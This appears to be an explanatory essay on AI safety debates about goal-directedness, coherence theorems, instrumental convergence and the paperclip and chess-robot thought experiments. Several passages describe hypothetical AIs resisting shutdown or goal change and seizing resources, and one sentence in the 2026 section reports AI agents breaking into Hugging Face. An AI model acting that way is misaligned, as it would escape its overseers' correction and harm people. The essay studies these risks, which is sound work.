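# How AI safety researchers rethought goal-directedness for machine-learning systems, 2018 to 2020

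## The fixed final goal in early arguments about AI risk, and why machine learning put it in doubt

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal organises what a system does. A thermostat has very little and a person planning a career has a good deal, though researchers disagree about how to define it. The idea matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because the best-known argument for worry starts from an AI that pursues one goal without limit. Philosophers and computer scientists developed this argument mostly in the 2000s, before neural networks came to dominate AI. Between 2018 and 2020 several researchers, including Rohin Shah, Eric Drexler, Evan Hubinger, Richard Ngo and Adam Shimi, re-examined its starting point, asking what it would mean for a trained system to have a goal and whether the systems that companies build are likely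 to have one.

### Paperclips, chess and the Riemann hypothesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else, as most people want money for what it buys. According to the older argument, roughly, an AI's final goal could be almost anything, but its instrumental goals are fairly predictable and rather alarming.

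The standard illustration comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, resisting anyone who tries to change its goal.

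In a companion to the paperclip example, an AI has the final goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, at the time an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. More computing power makes success likelier, so the AI converts the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into "computronium", matter arranged for computation. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists both examples under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI puts most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at human expense. Unlike the paperclip goal, the mathematical goal has a natural end, because one proof would be enough, yet the AI still converts the solar system.

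The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained the reasoning behind such stories in a March 2008 talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goals, because either would mean it plays less chess. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost any goal, including chess, and the robot's goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people while getting them.

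Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, so a machine's intelligence is no reason to expect it to abandon the goal of making paperclips. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain instrumental goals raise the chances of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five such instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming smarter, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources.

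### Expected utility

Both men had in mind economists' model of choice, which represents an agent's preferences with a utility function. This function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent, in this sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

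Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to each paperclip. It can run its own machine and get 100 paperclips for certain, an expected utility of 100. Or it can first try to seize the machine next door. It has a 60% chance of succeeding and making 300 paperclips, and a 40% chance of failing and having time to make only 50. The expected utility of trying is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 50 = 200, so the agent tries. The neighbour's objections affect this calculation only if the agent's utility function has a term for them.

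Omohundro argued that an AI would choose this way because an agent whose preferences break certain consistency axioms can lose resources without gaining anything, and a self-improving system would therefore repair such flaws in itself.

By the same arithmetic, a modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom considered an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but even a tiny gain in probability raises expected utility, so the agent will go on testing, and acquiring the means to test, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

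The argument depends heavily on that last condition, as Bostrom acknowledged: the agent must be able to acquire resources easily. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather or use resources efficiently, or that faces rivals of similar power. His most dramatic conclusions concern what he called a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious opposition.

### Why the goal was supposed to stay fixed

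An agent that wants X will usually expect to get less X if it changes itself to want Y instead, so it has reason not to make the change. Bostrom made this argument in 2003 and presented it as good news. He argued that if developers manage to give a superintelligence a friendly top goal, they can rely on it not to remove that goal.

Bostrom noted, however, that this reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing drives that change with their state and may have no top goal at all. It applies to a system with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and he took this as a reason to build superintelligence with such a goal structure. The fixed final goal was therefore partly a design recommendation. It assumed that engineers could choose a system's motivational architecture and write the goal into it. Machine learning, as it developed over the following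 fifteen years, did not give them that option.

### What training does to a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Data goes in as numbers, and other numbers come out, such as the probability of each possible next word in a sentence. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the network behaves well, without anyone programming that behavior.

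In training by imitation, the network receives an example of the desired behaviour, such as a sentence a person wrote, and predicts the next word from the words before it. The training procedure compares this prediction with the word the person used, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. After billions of such corrections, the network continues sentences much as people do.

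Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, needs no examples to copy. The network acts, for instance by playing a game, and a program scores the result, perhaps 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make moves that led to high scores more likely in similar positions. The word "reward" is a bit misleading because, in the basic set-up, the score goes to the training procedure and isn't given to the network as something it could want. After training, engineers can delete the scoring program without changing how the network plays.

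Either way, training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. Nobody writes "win" or "make paperclips" into the weights. The network may contain something that works like a goal, if having one helped it to score. It may instead contain many habits that happened to win in the situations that came up during training. Both earn the same score as long as they produce the same moves, so a high score is not enough to tell which one training produced.

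Omohundro had anticipated part of this. He said that his argument held for neural nets as much as for theorem provers or any other design, and he allowed that a system's goals might at first be buried in an algorithm. He thought that a system able to foresee its own later modifications would find those goals and state them clearly in order to protect them. But he had started by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. His argument therefore applies to neural nets that fit this definition, but it gives no reason to think that training will produce one.

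### Design objectives and an agent's own goals

In September 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguished a design objective, which is what a system was selected or trained to do well at, from an agent's own goal, which is what the agent wants to achieve. People who talk of "giving an AI a goal" conflate the two.

Evolution can select animals for a result that none of them has as a goal. It selected ants and bees for sustaining complex hierarchical societies, but no ant aims at the flourishing of its colony. Ants follow instincts that together produce that result. Ngo described this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", and applied it to the image classifiers of the time. He thought it probably also applied to two famous products of reinforcement learning: AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five,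 which played the team game Dota 2. Both played at the level of top professionals, and in Ngo's view they could do so without understanding what their design objective was or how their moves served it.

The distinction narrows the reach of instrumental convergence. The thesis concerns what would be useful to an agent with a final goal. Ngo argued that for dangerous behaviour to follow from this, the agent's goal must be large enough in scale for more power to help, and the agent must identify the useful means and pursue them even to extreme outcomes. He called this combination goal-directed agency, and thought it was an open question whether advanced AI would have it. The distinction does not make AI safe, however. Ngo pointed out that a system might accumulate a great deal of power by trading very well on the stock market, without understanding its effect on society or wanting power.

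He also suggested why the older picture feels so natural. People do pursue convergent instrumental goals, such as saving money, and can easily imagine doing so better if they were cleverer. But evolution also gave humans a direct desire for power, which makes it hard to say how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about means and ends. Humanity took over the planet through many individuals making slightly better tools or exploring a little further, without anyone planning across centuries.

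### Garfinkel's objections

Two years earlier, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, had questioned a related part of the argument. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) retold the paperclip story with a factory owner who finds a superintelligent AI on his doorstep, with a slot for inserting a goal. The owner writes "maximize paperclip production", puts it in the slot, and disaster follows. The story is odd because the AI is already highly capable before it has a goal. Garfinkel said that machine learning research loosely runs in the reverse order: developers specify a goal or some means of feedback, and the system becomes more capable under that direction.

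Garfinkel also doubted that human preferences are so intricate that a machine must get them fatally wrong. Bostrom had written that an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Garfinkel replied to this general line of thought that machine learning already produces nuanced behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter. This is a good reply to the claim that developers must write a perfect specification to avoid catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about the goals a system might have. A network that recognises faces or behaves as people like has met a design objective, which leaves open what goals, if any, it has of its own. Garfinkel called none of his concerns decisive and still thought AI safety a promising field.

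Garfinkel's more general objection was published in 2020, in a long interview with Howie Lempel for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded about a year earlier according to Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. The objection is that orthogonality and instrumental convergence are claims about the space of possible minds. They imply that a great many possible agents, perhaps most of those with large-scale goals, would behave terribly, but not that anyone will build one. Similarly, most ways of assembling an aircraft's parts produce something that cannot fly, but a passenger can infer very little from this about the aircraft at the gate, because engineers do not pick designs at random.

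Bostrom's 2012 paper holds up fairly well against this criticism if read narrowly. It says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine any particular goal, and it concludes that nobody may "blithely assume" that a superintelligence would be harmless. Using the two theses as a forecast requires a further premise about how developers arrive at their systems, for instance that training tends to produce agents with large-scale goals, or that customers will pay for such agents. Someone who believes in the danger can accept Garfinkel's point and defend such a premise. Much of the work from 2018 to 2020 either attempts this defense or explains why it might fail.

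### The main texts, 2018 to 2020

- **May 2018:** Laurent Orseau and two co-authors, *Agents and Devices*, on telling from behaviour whether a system is an agent.
- **December 2018 to January 2019:** Rohin Shah, a series of essays on whether capable AI must be goal-directed.
- **January 2019:** Eric Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence*, on advanced AI as a collection of services.
- **February 2019:** Richard Ngo, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, on what consistency axioms can predict.
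- **June 2019:** Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on trained systems that themselves search for ways to meet an objective.
- **June and July 2020:** Adam Shimi and Michele Campolo, posts on how to define goal-directedness.
- **September 2020:** Richard Ngo, a long argument about AI risk from first principles, with six graded criteria for goal-directedness.

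## Do coherence theorems show that capable AI will pursue goals?

Omohundro's claim that a self-improving AI would repair its own inconsistencies draws on the coherence theorems, a family of results in decision theory. They show that if an agent's preferences obey certain consistency axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function. People in AI safety used the theorems to argue that a superintelligent machine must obey the axioms, so it must be an expected-utility maximiser, so it must pursue goals in the dangerous way Bostrom described. In December 2018 Rohin Shah, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that the last step does not follow. Researchers were still arguing about it in 2026.

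### The axioms and the money pump

The best-known coherence theorem dates from the 1940s and is the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It deals with choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, for example a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry. An agent has consistent preferences, in the theorem's sense, if they obey four axioms:

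- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to an otherwise identical lottery with the same chance of B.

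An agent like this chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, with utilities that come from its own choices. If it likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, we can give the apple a utility of 1 and the cherry 0. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between an apple and a cherry exactly as good as a certain banana. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the apple and otherwise the cherry, the banana's utility is 0.7. The theorem does not restrict what the outcomes are or which of them the agent likes.

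The usual reason for obeying the axioms, which Omohundro gave, is that breaking them can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, in each case strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. These circular preferences break transitivity. If the agent starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again and three cents less, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost three dollars.

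Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has to be worse off by its own standards, so AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) assumes that the agent wants every kind of fruit and could have bought some with the money it lost. The agent's strategy is then "dominated", because refusing to trade never does worse and in this situation certainly does better.

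### Yudkowsky's argument from optimisation

The best case for applying coherence theorems to AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His argument is about the kind of system that strong optimisation produces, and it doesn't assume that the system would learn the theorem and choose to follow it.

If a human can predict that an agent will waste what it values, the waste is easy to detect, so a strong and general enough optimisation process will also detect it and replace the wasteful behaviour with something better. Humans looking at a highly optimised agent should therefore not expect to predict any specific way it will violate the axioms. The agent may have subtle flaws that nobody can spot, but to humans it will look like an expected-utility maximiser.

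In a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described how training might make a system coherent piece by piece. In his example, a system trades five apples on Monday for something that it exchanges on Tuesday for two oranges, which it then trades for four apples, so it ends up with one apple fewer. Training that penalises this loss makes those particular decisions more consistent with each other. Many such corrections leave a system that approximates an expected-utility maximiser, though nothing inside it enforces consistency everywhere.

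The argument covers only agents that have undergone enough optimisation. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival would meet this condition. He described an exception, in which developers apply large amounts of computing power to a fixed set of known algorithms and somehow stop the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents.

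Whether the argument works matters for choosing among safety proposals. As Shah understood it, if mathematics determines everything about a superintelligent agent except its utility function, developers can influence the agent only through that function and can reject any safety proposal that works another way.

### A utility function for every policy

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a superintelligent agent would look consistent to humans, because it could notice any exploitable flaw that they could. But he denied that looking like an expected-utility maximiser reveals much about how the agent will behave.

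Take any policy at all, and define a utility function over whole histories of observations and actions. A history gets 1 if the system follows the policy at every step, and 0 if it ever departs from it. A system that follows the policy is certain to get 1, and no policy can get more, so the system maximises expected utility. (Shah's own formula awards 1 at every step, which comes to the same thing if the run never ends.)

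Even a robot that twitches at random can be described as maximising a utility function. Suppose a random-number generator makes it jerk left or right each second. Over three seconds there are eight possible sequences, and the robot happens to go left, right, right. If that sequence has a utility of 1 and the other seven have 0, the robot has maximised its utility. If it breaks down in the fourth second, its behaviour still maximises a utility function, one that ranks breaking down at that moment above everything else.

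The robot moves at random and is not trying to twitch. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, because it might gather resources to keep itself running. The random robot doesn't gather resources. Nobody can run a money pump on it either, since there is nothing it wants to keep.

Every possible policy maximises some utility function, so the theorem rules out no behaviour. Shah used "goal-directed" intuitively, for behaviour that seems aimed at something, and the twitching robot is not goal-directed in that sense. Being able to model a system as an expected-utility maximiser therefore does not show that it is goal-directed. It also does not help predict what the system will do. In a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) compared the robot's tailored utility function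 to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. One can say this after any event, but it does not help predict the next one.

One objection is that the twitching robot is stupid, while the argument was about superintelligence. Shah replied that an agent could in principle have an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, and still not use it to choose its actions. He fully agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but said this is a fact about people, or about the processes that build agents, and the argument needs it as a separate premise. He was attacking only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals. He made an exception for systems that maximise an explicit utility function they contain. People can only write down fairly simple functions, and he expected those to produce goal-directed behaviour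 most of the time.

He later explained that he saw the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so a full list of an agent's choices between them has 45 entries. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the 10 outcomes contains the same information. The saving is far greater with lotteries. There are infinitely many ways to spread probability over 10 outcomes, but if the agent obeys the axioms, 10 utilities determine its preferences among all of them. The theorem doesn't specify what those utilities are, and how dangerous an AI is depends on which outcomes have high utility.

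Shah also illustrated the gap by imagining an AI in a deterministic universe that it can predict perfectly. The AI has no use for probabilities, so most of the axioms don't apply. Roughly all that remains is transitivity, which means that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous should think so in this universe too, but it would be odd if one could derive a catastrophe from transitivity.

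### States and trajectories

The twitching robot passes the test because Shah's utility function applies to whole histories. Yudkowsky evidently had something stricter in mind, and in February 2019 Ngo tried to work out what it could be. He concluded that Shah was broadly right, but that the question was more complicated than Shah had made it look.

Ngo began by noting that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, over hypothetical choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Yudkowsky's claim, however, was about observable behaviour over time in agents that have to guess the probabilities. Applying the theorem to such behaviour requires specifying what the agent's preferences are about, and Ngo considered two options. The preferences could be about states, which are snapshots of the world, so that the agent wants to spend its time in good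 states and doesn't care how it reached them. Or they could be about trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions.

He illustrated the difference with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up $150 poorer. This is another money pump if the traveller's preferences are about states, but if they are about trajectories, the traveller may simply like round trips. Yudkowsky had used the circular journey as an example of inconsistency, so he seems to have meant preferences about states.

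But preferences about states leave out a lot of what people want. Ngo gave the example of an author who hopes to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any single year doesn't contain enough information to settle whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the case of a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and who wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that the rest had come before it. Moral rules about how to act, which nearly everyone follows to some extent, also concern how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. No theorem requires an agent to care only about states.

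Preferences over trajectories can account for the author and the musician, but they can also account for any other behavior. As in Shah's construction, whatever an agent does over the period of observation, some preference ranks that trajectory as the best one available.

Even the narrower definition turned out to be leaky. On that definition, an agent is consistent if there is some way of assigning rewards to states such that every action it takes is the best one available, counting both the immediate reward and what it can expect afterwards. An agent that is indifferent to everything meets this trivially, since no action is ever worse than another. One can exclude agents that are indifferent too often, but someone has to decide how often is too often. (A reader pointed out that exact ties are vanishingly rare if rewards vary continuously, which helps a little with this problem and not with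 the others.)

Real agents act on incomplete information, so a fair test would ask whether they do what is best given their beliefs. But behaviour alone doesn't reveal what an agent believes. Someone who pays to travel in a circle may have thought a large prize was waiting in Berkeley. For any limited record of behaviour, some set of starting beliefs, perhaps a very strange one, justifies all of it. One can require the starting beliefs to be reasonable, but there is no agreement on what counts as reasonable.

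Ngo's last difficulty was that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home older and with new memories. Most people would call it inconsistent to refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, but strictly speaking the second offer is different, because accepting it leads to having an ice cream and remembering having refused one.

Shah later found most of his technical content in the philosopher James Dreier's 1996 paper *Rational Preference*, which argues that no behaviour can reveal intransitive preferences if one distinguishes outcomes finely enough. Dreier's remedy was to ask people whether they were drawing such fine distinctions. This seems sensible enough for people, but it relies on evidence other than choices.

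After Ngo's repairs, Yudkowsky's claim was roughly that highly optimised agents will look consistent with respect to outcomes sorted by the features humans find important, except for features that extend over time. The claim also required the agents to have reasonable starting beliefs and not to be indifferent too often. It may well be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because none of those qualifications appears in the mathematics. Ngo thought it better to stop using formal consistency to predict real behaviour and to talk about goal-directedness in Shah's sense, which is openly subjective.

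### Coarser outcomes, and what the theorem was for

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, tried to defend Yudkowsky's claim against Ngo's criticism. He proposed treating trajectories as the same outcome whenever no optimisation process that might exist in our part of the universe would favour one over another. Presumably no such process would favour a robot twitching left-right-right over one twitching right-left-left, so both count as the same outcome. A utility function then can't rate one above the other, and Shah's construction no longer works.

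This is a reasonable repair, and Dai thought it closer to normal practice in decision theory, where outcomes are usually things that somebody might care about. The random robot can still be described as an agent that is indifferent between the outcomes it meets, so Ngo's problem with indifference remains. The repair also requires knowing in advance what kinds of things optimisation processes care about. Ngo replied that anyone who has such facts about likely goals can argue from them directly and gains little from using the theorem.

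Alex Turner's mathematical work on power-seeking shows how much depends on this choice. Turner assigned rewards at random to the states of a simple environment and asked what the best policy would be for an agent that cares enough about the distant future. Under most assignments, the best policy steers towards parts of the environment that keep more final states within reach, which is a kind of power-seeking. Twitching is best only under unusual rewards. But if each complete trajectory is instead assigned an independent random utility, any given sequence of twitches is as likely as any other trajectory to have the highest utility. So whether most utility functions lead to power-seeking depends on whether they apply to states or to trajectories, and the coherence theorems don't determine which.

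Dai also doubted that Yudkowsky had ever held the view under attack, since Yudkowsky had distinguished powerful agents from highly optimised ones and his institute was researching agents that accept correction. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, made a similar complaint when LessWrong reviewed its best posts of 2018. On Kosoy's reading, the theorem was meant to show that expected-utility maximisation is the right way to model an agent *if* it is goal-directed, not that an intelligent agent has goals. Kosoy accepted Shah's central argument but drew a different conclusion, that the theorem's assumptions are too weak for studying goal-directed behaviour and researchers should look for better ones.

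Shah replied that his post missed this point on purpose. He agreed that the theorem describes how a goal-directed agent should think. But he had often heard people use it to argue that a superintelligence would have goals, and readers came away from Yudkowsky's talks and essays with that impression whether or not Yudkowsky intended it. Shah thought the arguments for AI risk rested on intuitions about what people will build rather than on a theorem, but he did not think they were wrong.

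In the same discussion, he said he had come to think powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed. When he wrote the post, he had expected that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would not lead to human-level AI, but he now thought it had a better chance. He changed his view because of how developers might train AI, not because of the theorem.

### Grace's force towards consistency

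Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, thought people were drawing too much from Shah's argument. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) objected that the argument dealt only with logical implication, when what matters is probability. The theorems may allow every behaviour and still make some much more likely than others.

Her second point was that an observer who can make sense of an agent's behaviour has not shown that the agent is consistent. That depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She gave the example of an assistant program arranging a gym membership:

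1. It offers $5 a week for a basic membership.
2. It agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes.
3. It accepts a discount of $1 for using the gym only in the evenings.

Its user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. One can invent a utility function that ranks exactly this sequence highest. But suppose the program's only internal goals are to get its user a membership, a better membership and more money, and it weighs these against each other differently in each comparison. Then by its own standards it has given money away, and it has a reason to change, which would change its behaviour too.

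Grace compared this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second seems more likely to move eventually.

This pressure could come from the agent itself, its makers, or competition with agents that waste less. Grace guessed that it would usually make an agent more goal-directed in Shah's sense, because an agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it has less effect than one that consistently does either. She also expected agents changed in this way to stay close to their original preferences. For example, an agent that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of red and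 blue balls.

She was careful about how strong the force might be. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still fail simple tests such as the Allais paradox. In a standard version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so the pair of answers violates the independence axiom. Many people stand by both answers even after hearing this explained.

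AI Impacts later listed the conditions an agent must meet to correct its own inconsistent preferences. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the flaw is a logical relation among preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The likely loss must be large enough to justify the effort. The agent must be able to change its own preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change them, when it could equally reason that each trade was an improvement and so worth the money. An AI that edits its own code might meet all these conditions, but it is not guaranteed to.

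Ngo objected that Grace relied on inner preferences without explaining what they are. The closest she came to defining them was as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. That describes behaviour, so Shah's criticism applies again. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game. A character with more points is further from death, and one could prove theorems about the points. Real people also die if they take enough damage, but a doctor who set out to design an artificial liver with the most health points would have learned nothing about cells or metabolism. Ngo thought that people who design AI around utilities, without an account of its concepts and desires, make a similar mistake.

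Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that health points would be extremely useful to a doctor deciding which patients to treat first, even if nobody had defined "damage" properly. Ngo conceded this and said that economists use utilities in much the same way, but he worried about using the idea to predict or design what goes on inside a system. Grace's gym example seems to partly survive his objection, since we can recognise conflicting tendencies inside a program without a finished theory of preference. However, the program must have something inside it that can reasonably be called a preference.

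Shah's answer to Grace left surprisingly little disagreement. He thought her argument made sense for an agent that already cares about something fairly simple. His objection was to an earlier step, which they came to describe as going from being intelligent to *weakly* having goals. The force Grace described acts at the next step, from weakly to *strongly* having goals. Both agreed that this force probably vanishes where there are no goals at all, and that nobody knew how strong it is elsewhere. Shah thought it fairly likely, but not obvious, that a superintelligent system would care about something. For example, he thought it questionable at best to say that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything.

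### Whether avoiding waste requires a utility function

Up to this point, nearly everyone had granted that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid wasting what it values. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied this in 2023, in *There are no coherence theorems*. The title is provocative, since Thornley accepted von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that an agent which obeys their axioms can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. But Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent which breaks the axioms will end up with a dominated strategy.

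The weak point of the coherence argument is its assumption that preferences are complete. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome. If it were indifferent, adding $100 to the Paris job would make it prefer Paris. But it may prefer Paris with the bonus to Paris without it and still have no preference between Paris with the bonus and Rome. Many people feel this way about hard choices. Such an agent violates completeness, because it neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them.

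The agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Suppose it holds the Paris job with the $100 bonus, and someone offers it Rome. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. Someone then offers plain Paris in exchange for Rome, and again it has no preference. If it accepts, it has given up $100 for nothing. Under the rule, it refuses plain Paris because it has already given up Paris with the bonus, and it stays with Rome. It never ends up with something worse than it could have had, and its preferences between the jobs remain incomplete.

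The rule takes account of the past, so Shah's method can still supply a utility function over the agent's whole trajectory. But every agent maximises expected utility if outcomes are whole trajectories, which makes the original argument's conclusion empty. The conclusion has content if outcomes are ordinary things like jobs and fruit, but an agent can avoid waste without maximising expected utility over those. Adam Bales, another philosopher, examined the same inference in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and also concluded that it fails.

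Not everyone accepted this. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title straightforwardly wrong and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a later essay sympathetic to doubts about utility maximisation, reports that Thornley struggled to give concrete examples when readers asked. Perhaps real training processes tend to produce complete preferences anyway, but researchers would have to study training to find out.

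### Rewards, outcomes and the 2026 exchange

In the second half of 2026 the argument resumed in the comments under Shah's post, where Yudkowsky wrote that the objection seemed to him to have missed the point entirely. He returned to the example of penny trades among apples, bananas and cherries. He argued that in almost any reinforcement-learning environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles score worse, so training removes them. In his view, natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly act as if they ranked their desires. One can imagine an agent with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but he argued that training would remove that preference. He cited that July's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a case of AI systems consistent enough to carry out a long plan.

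In the fruit example, suppose training scores an agent on the fruit and money it holds after 300 trades. An agent that circles finishes with its original apple and $3 less than an agent that declines every offer. Training therefore makes circling less likely, whether or not circling maximizes some exotic utility function.

Another commenter replied that the argument for dangerous AI has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, and one has to give a reason why they would. The second is that a highly competent agent to which outcomes matter will seek the alarming instrumental goals. Shah's point was only that the second part does not work without the first. Yudkowsky had now argued that developers train AI by rewarding outcomes, which the commenter called "a totally valid argument" for the first part. Companies were already doing this, especially where a program can check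 whether the AI's answer is correct. The commenter complained that Yudkowsky's earlier writings tended to assume the first part without arguing for it.

Some still disputed the title of Shah's post. One reader thought it false and misleading, since developers do roughly train for reward and Shah had never denied that this could produce goal-directed behaviour. A defender of the title answered that the usual argument starts from an agent satisfying its own preferences, whatever they are, and that this alone doesn't imply a concern for outcomes. If "doing better" means scoring well on a measure of future outcomes, the concern does follow, but mostly because that definition already assumes it.

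Shah's side has the stronger logical argument, but Yudkowsky's reply makes the practical worry more pressing because it relies on what developers actually do, not on a theorem about all intelligent agents. The reply also supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem seemed to. Training penalises waste when it lowers the score, in situations like those that come up in training, and a system can meet its design objective by scoring well without wanting the outcomes for their own sake. The commenter who had set out the two parts strongly expected future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but saw no airtight proof that they must, and thought this gap left safety researchers something to work with.

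## Useful AI without goals of its own: the proposals of Shah and Drexler

Since training can reward good outcomes without producing a system that has those outcomes as its goals, developers might be able to build AI that is very useful but has no far-reaching goals. Shah looked for designs of this kind. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early books on nanotechnology, thought companies were already building such systems and could keep doing so well beyond human ability. Judging either proposal requires an account of what it would mean for a system to have a goal, and Shah began with that question.

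### Tic-tac-toe with the rules reversed

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay from the same series as his criticism of the coherence argument, Shah proposed that a system is goal-directed if an observer can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal.

He illustrated this with two tic-tac-toe players. One uses the minimax algorithm, which follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the algorithm, and plays the move with the highest guaranteed score. The other player has a table that lists a move for each position that can arise, of which there are fewer than 6,000. If someone filled in the table by copying minimax's moves, the two play identically.

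Suppose the rule changes so that whoever gets three in a row loses. A player has the top-left and top-middle squares, and the top-right corner is free. Under the old rule, the table player and the minimax player would both take the corner and win. The table player still takes it, and loses. The minimax player searches using the new rule, so it scores the corner as −1 and moves elsewhere. Assuming that the minimax player is trying to win correctly predicts how it plays a game it has never played before, but the same assumption gives the wrong prediction for the table player.

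A minimax player with the old rule fixed in its code would also take the corner. Its goal would then look more like "get three in a row" than "win", although nobody could have told these goals apart by watching ordinary games.

Shah wanted to count goals like human well-being, but not "pick actions that start with the letter A" or the goal of following its table, which the table player could be said to have. He admitted that he didn't know how to draw this line in theory, so the test relies on our sense of what a reasonable goal is. A reader pointed out that somebody with a goal must have made the table. Shah agreed, but said that this goal need not be inside the system or concern the long term. In Ngo's later terms, the maker's goal is a design objective.

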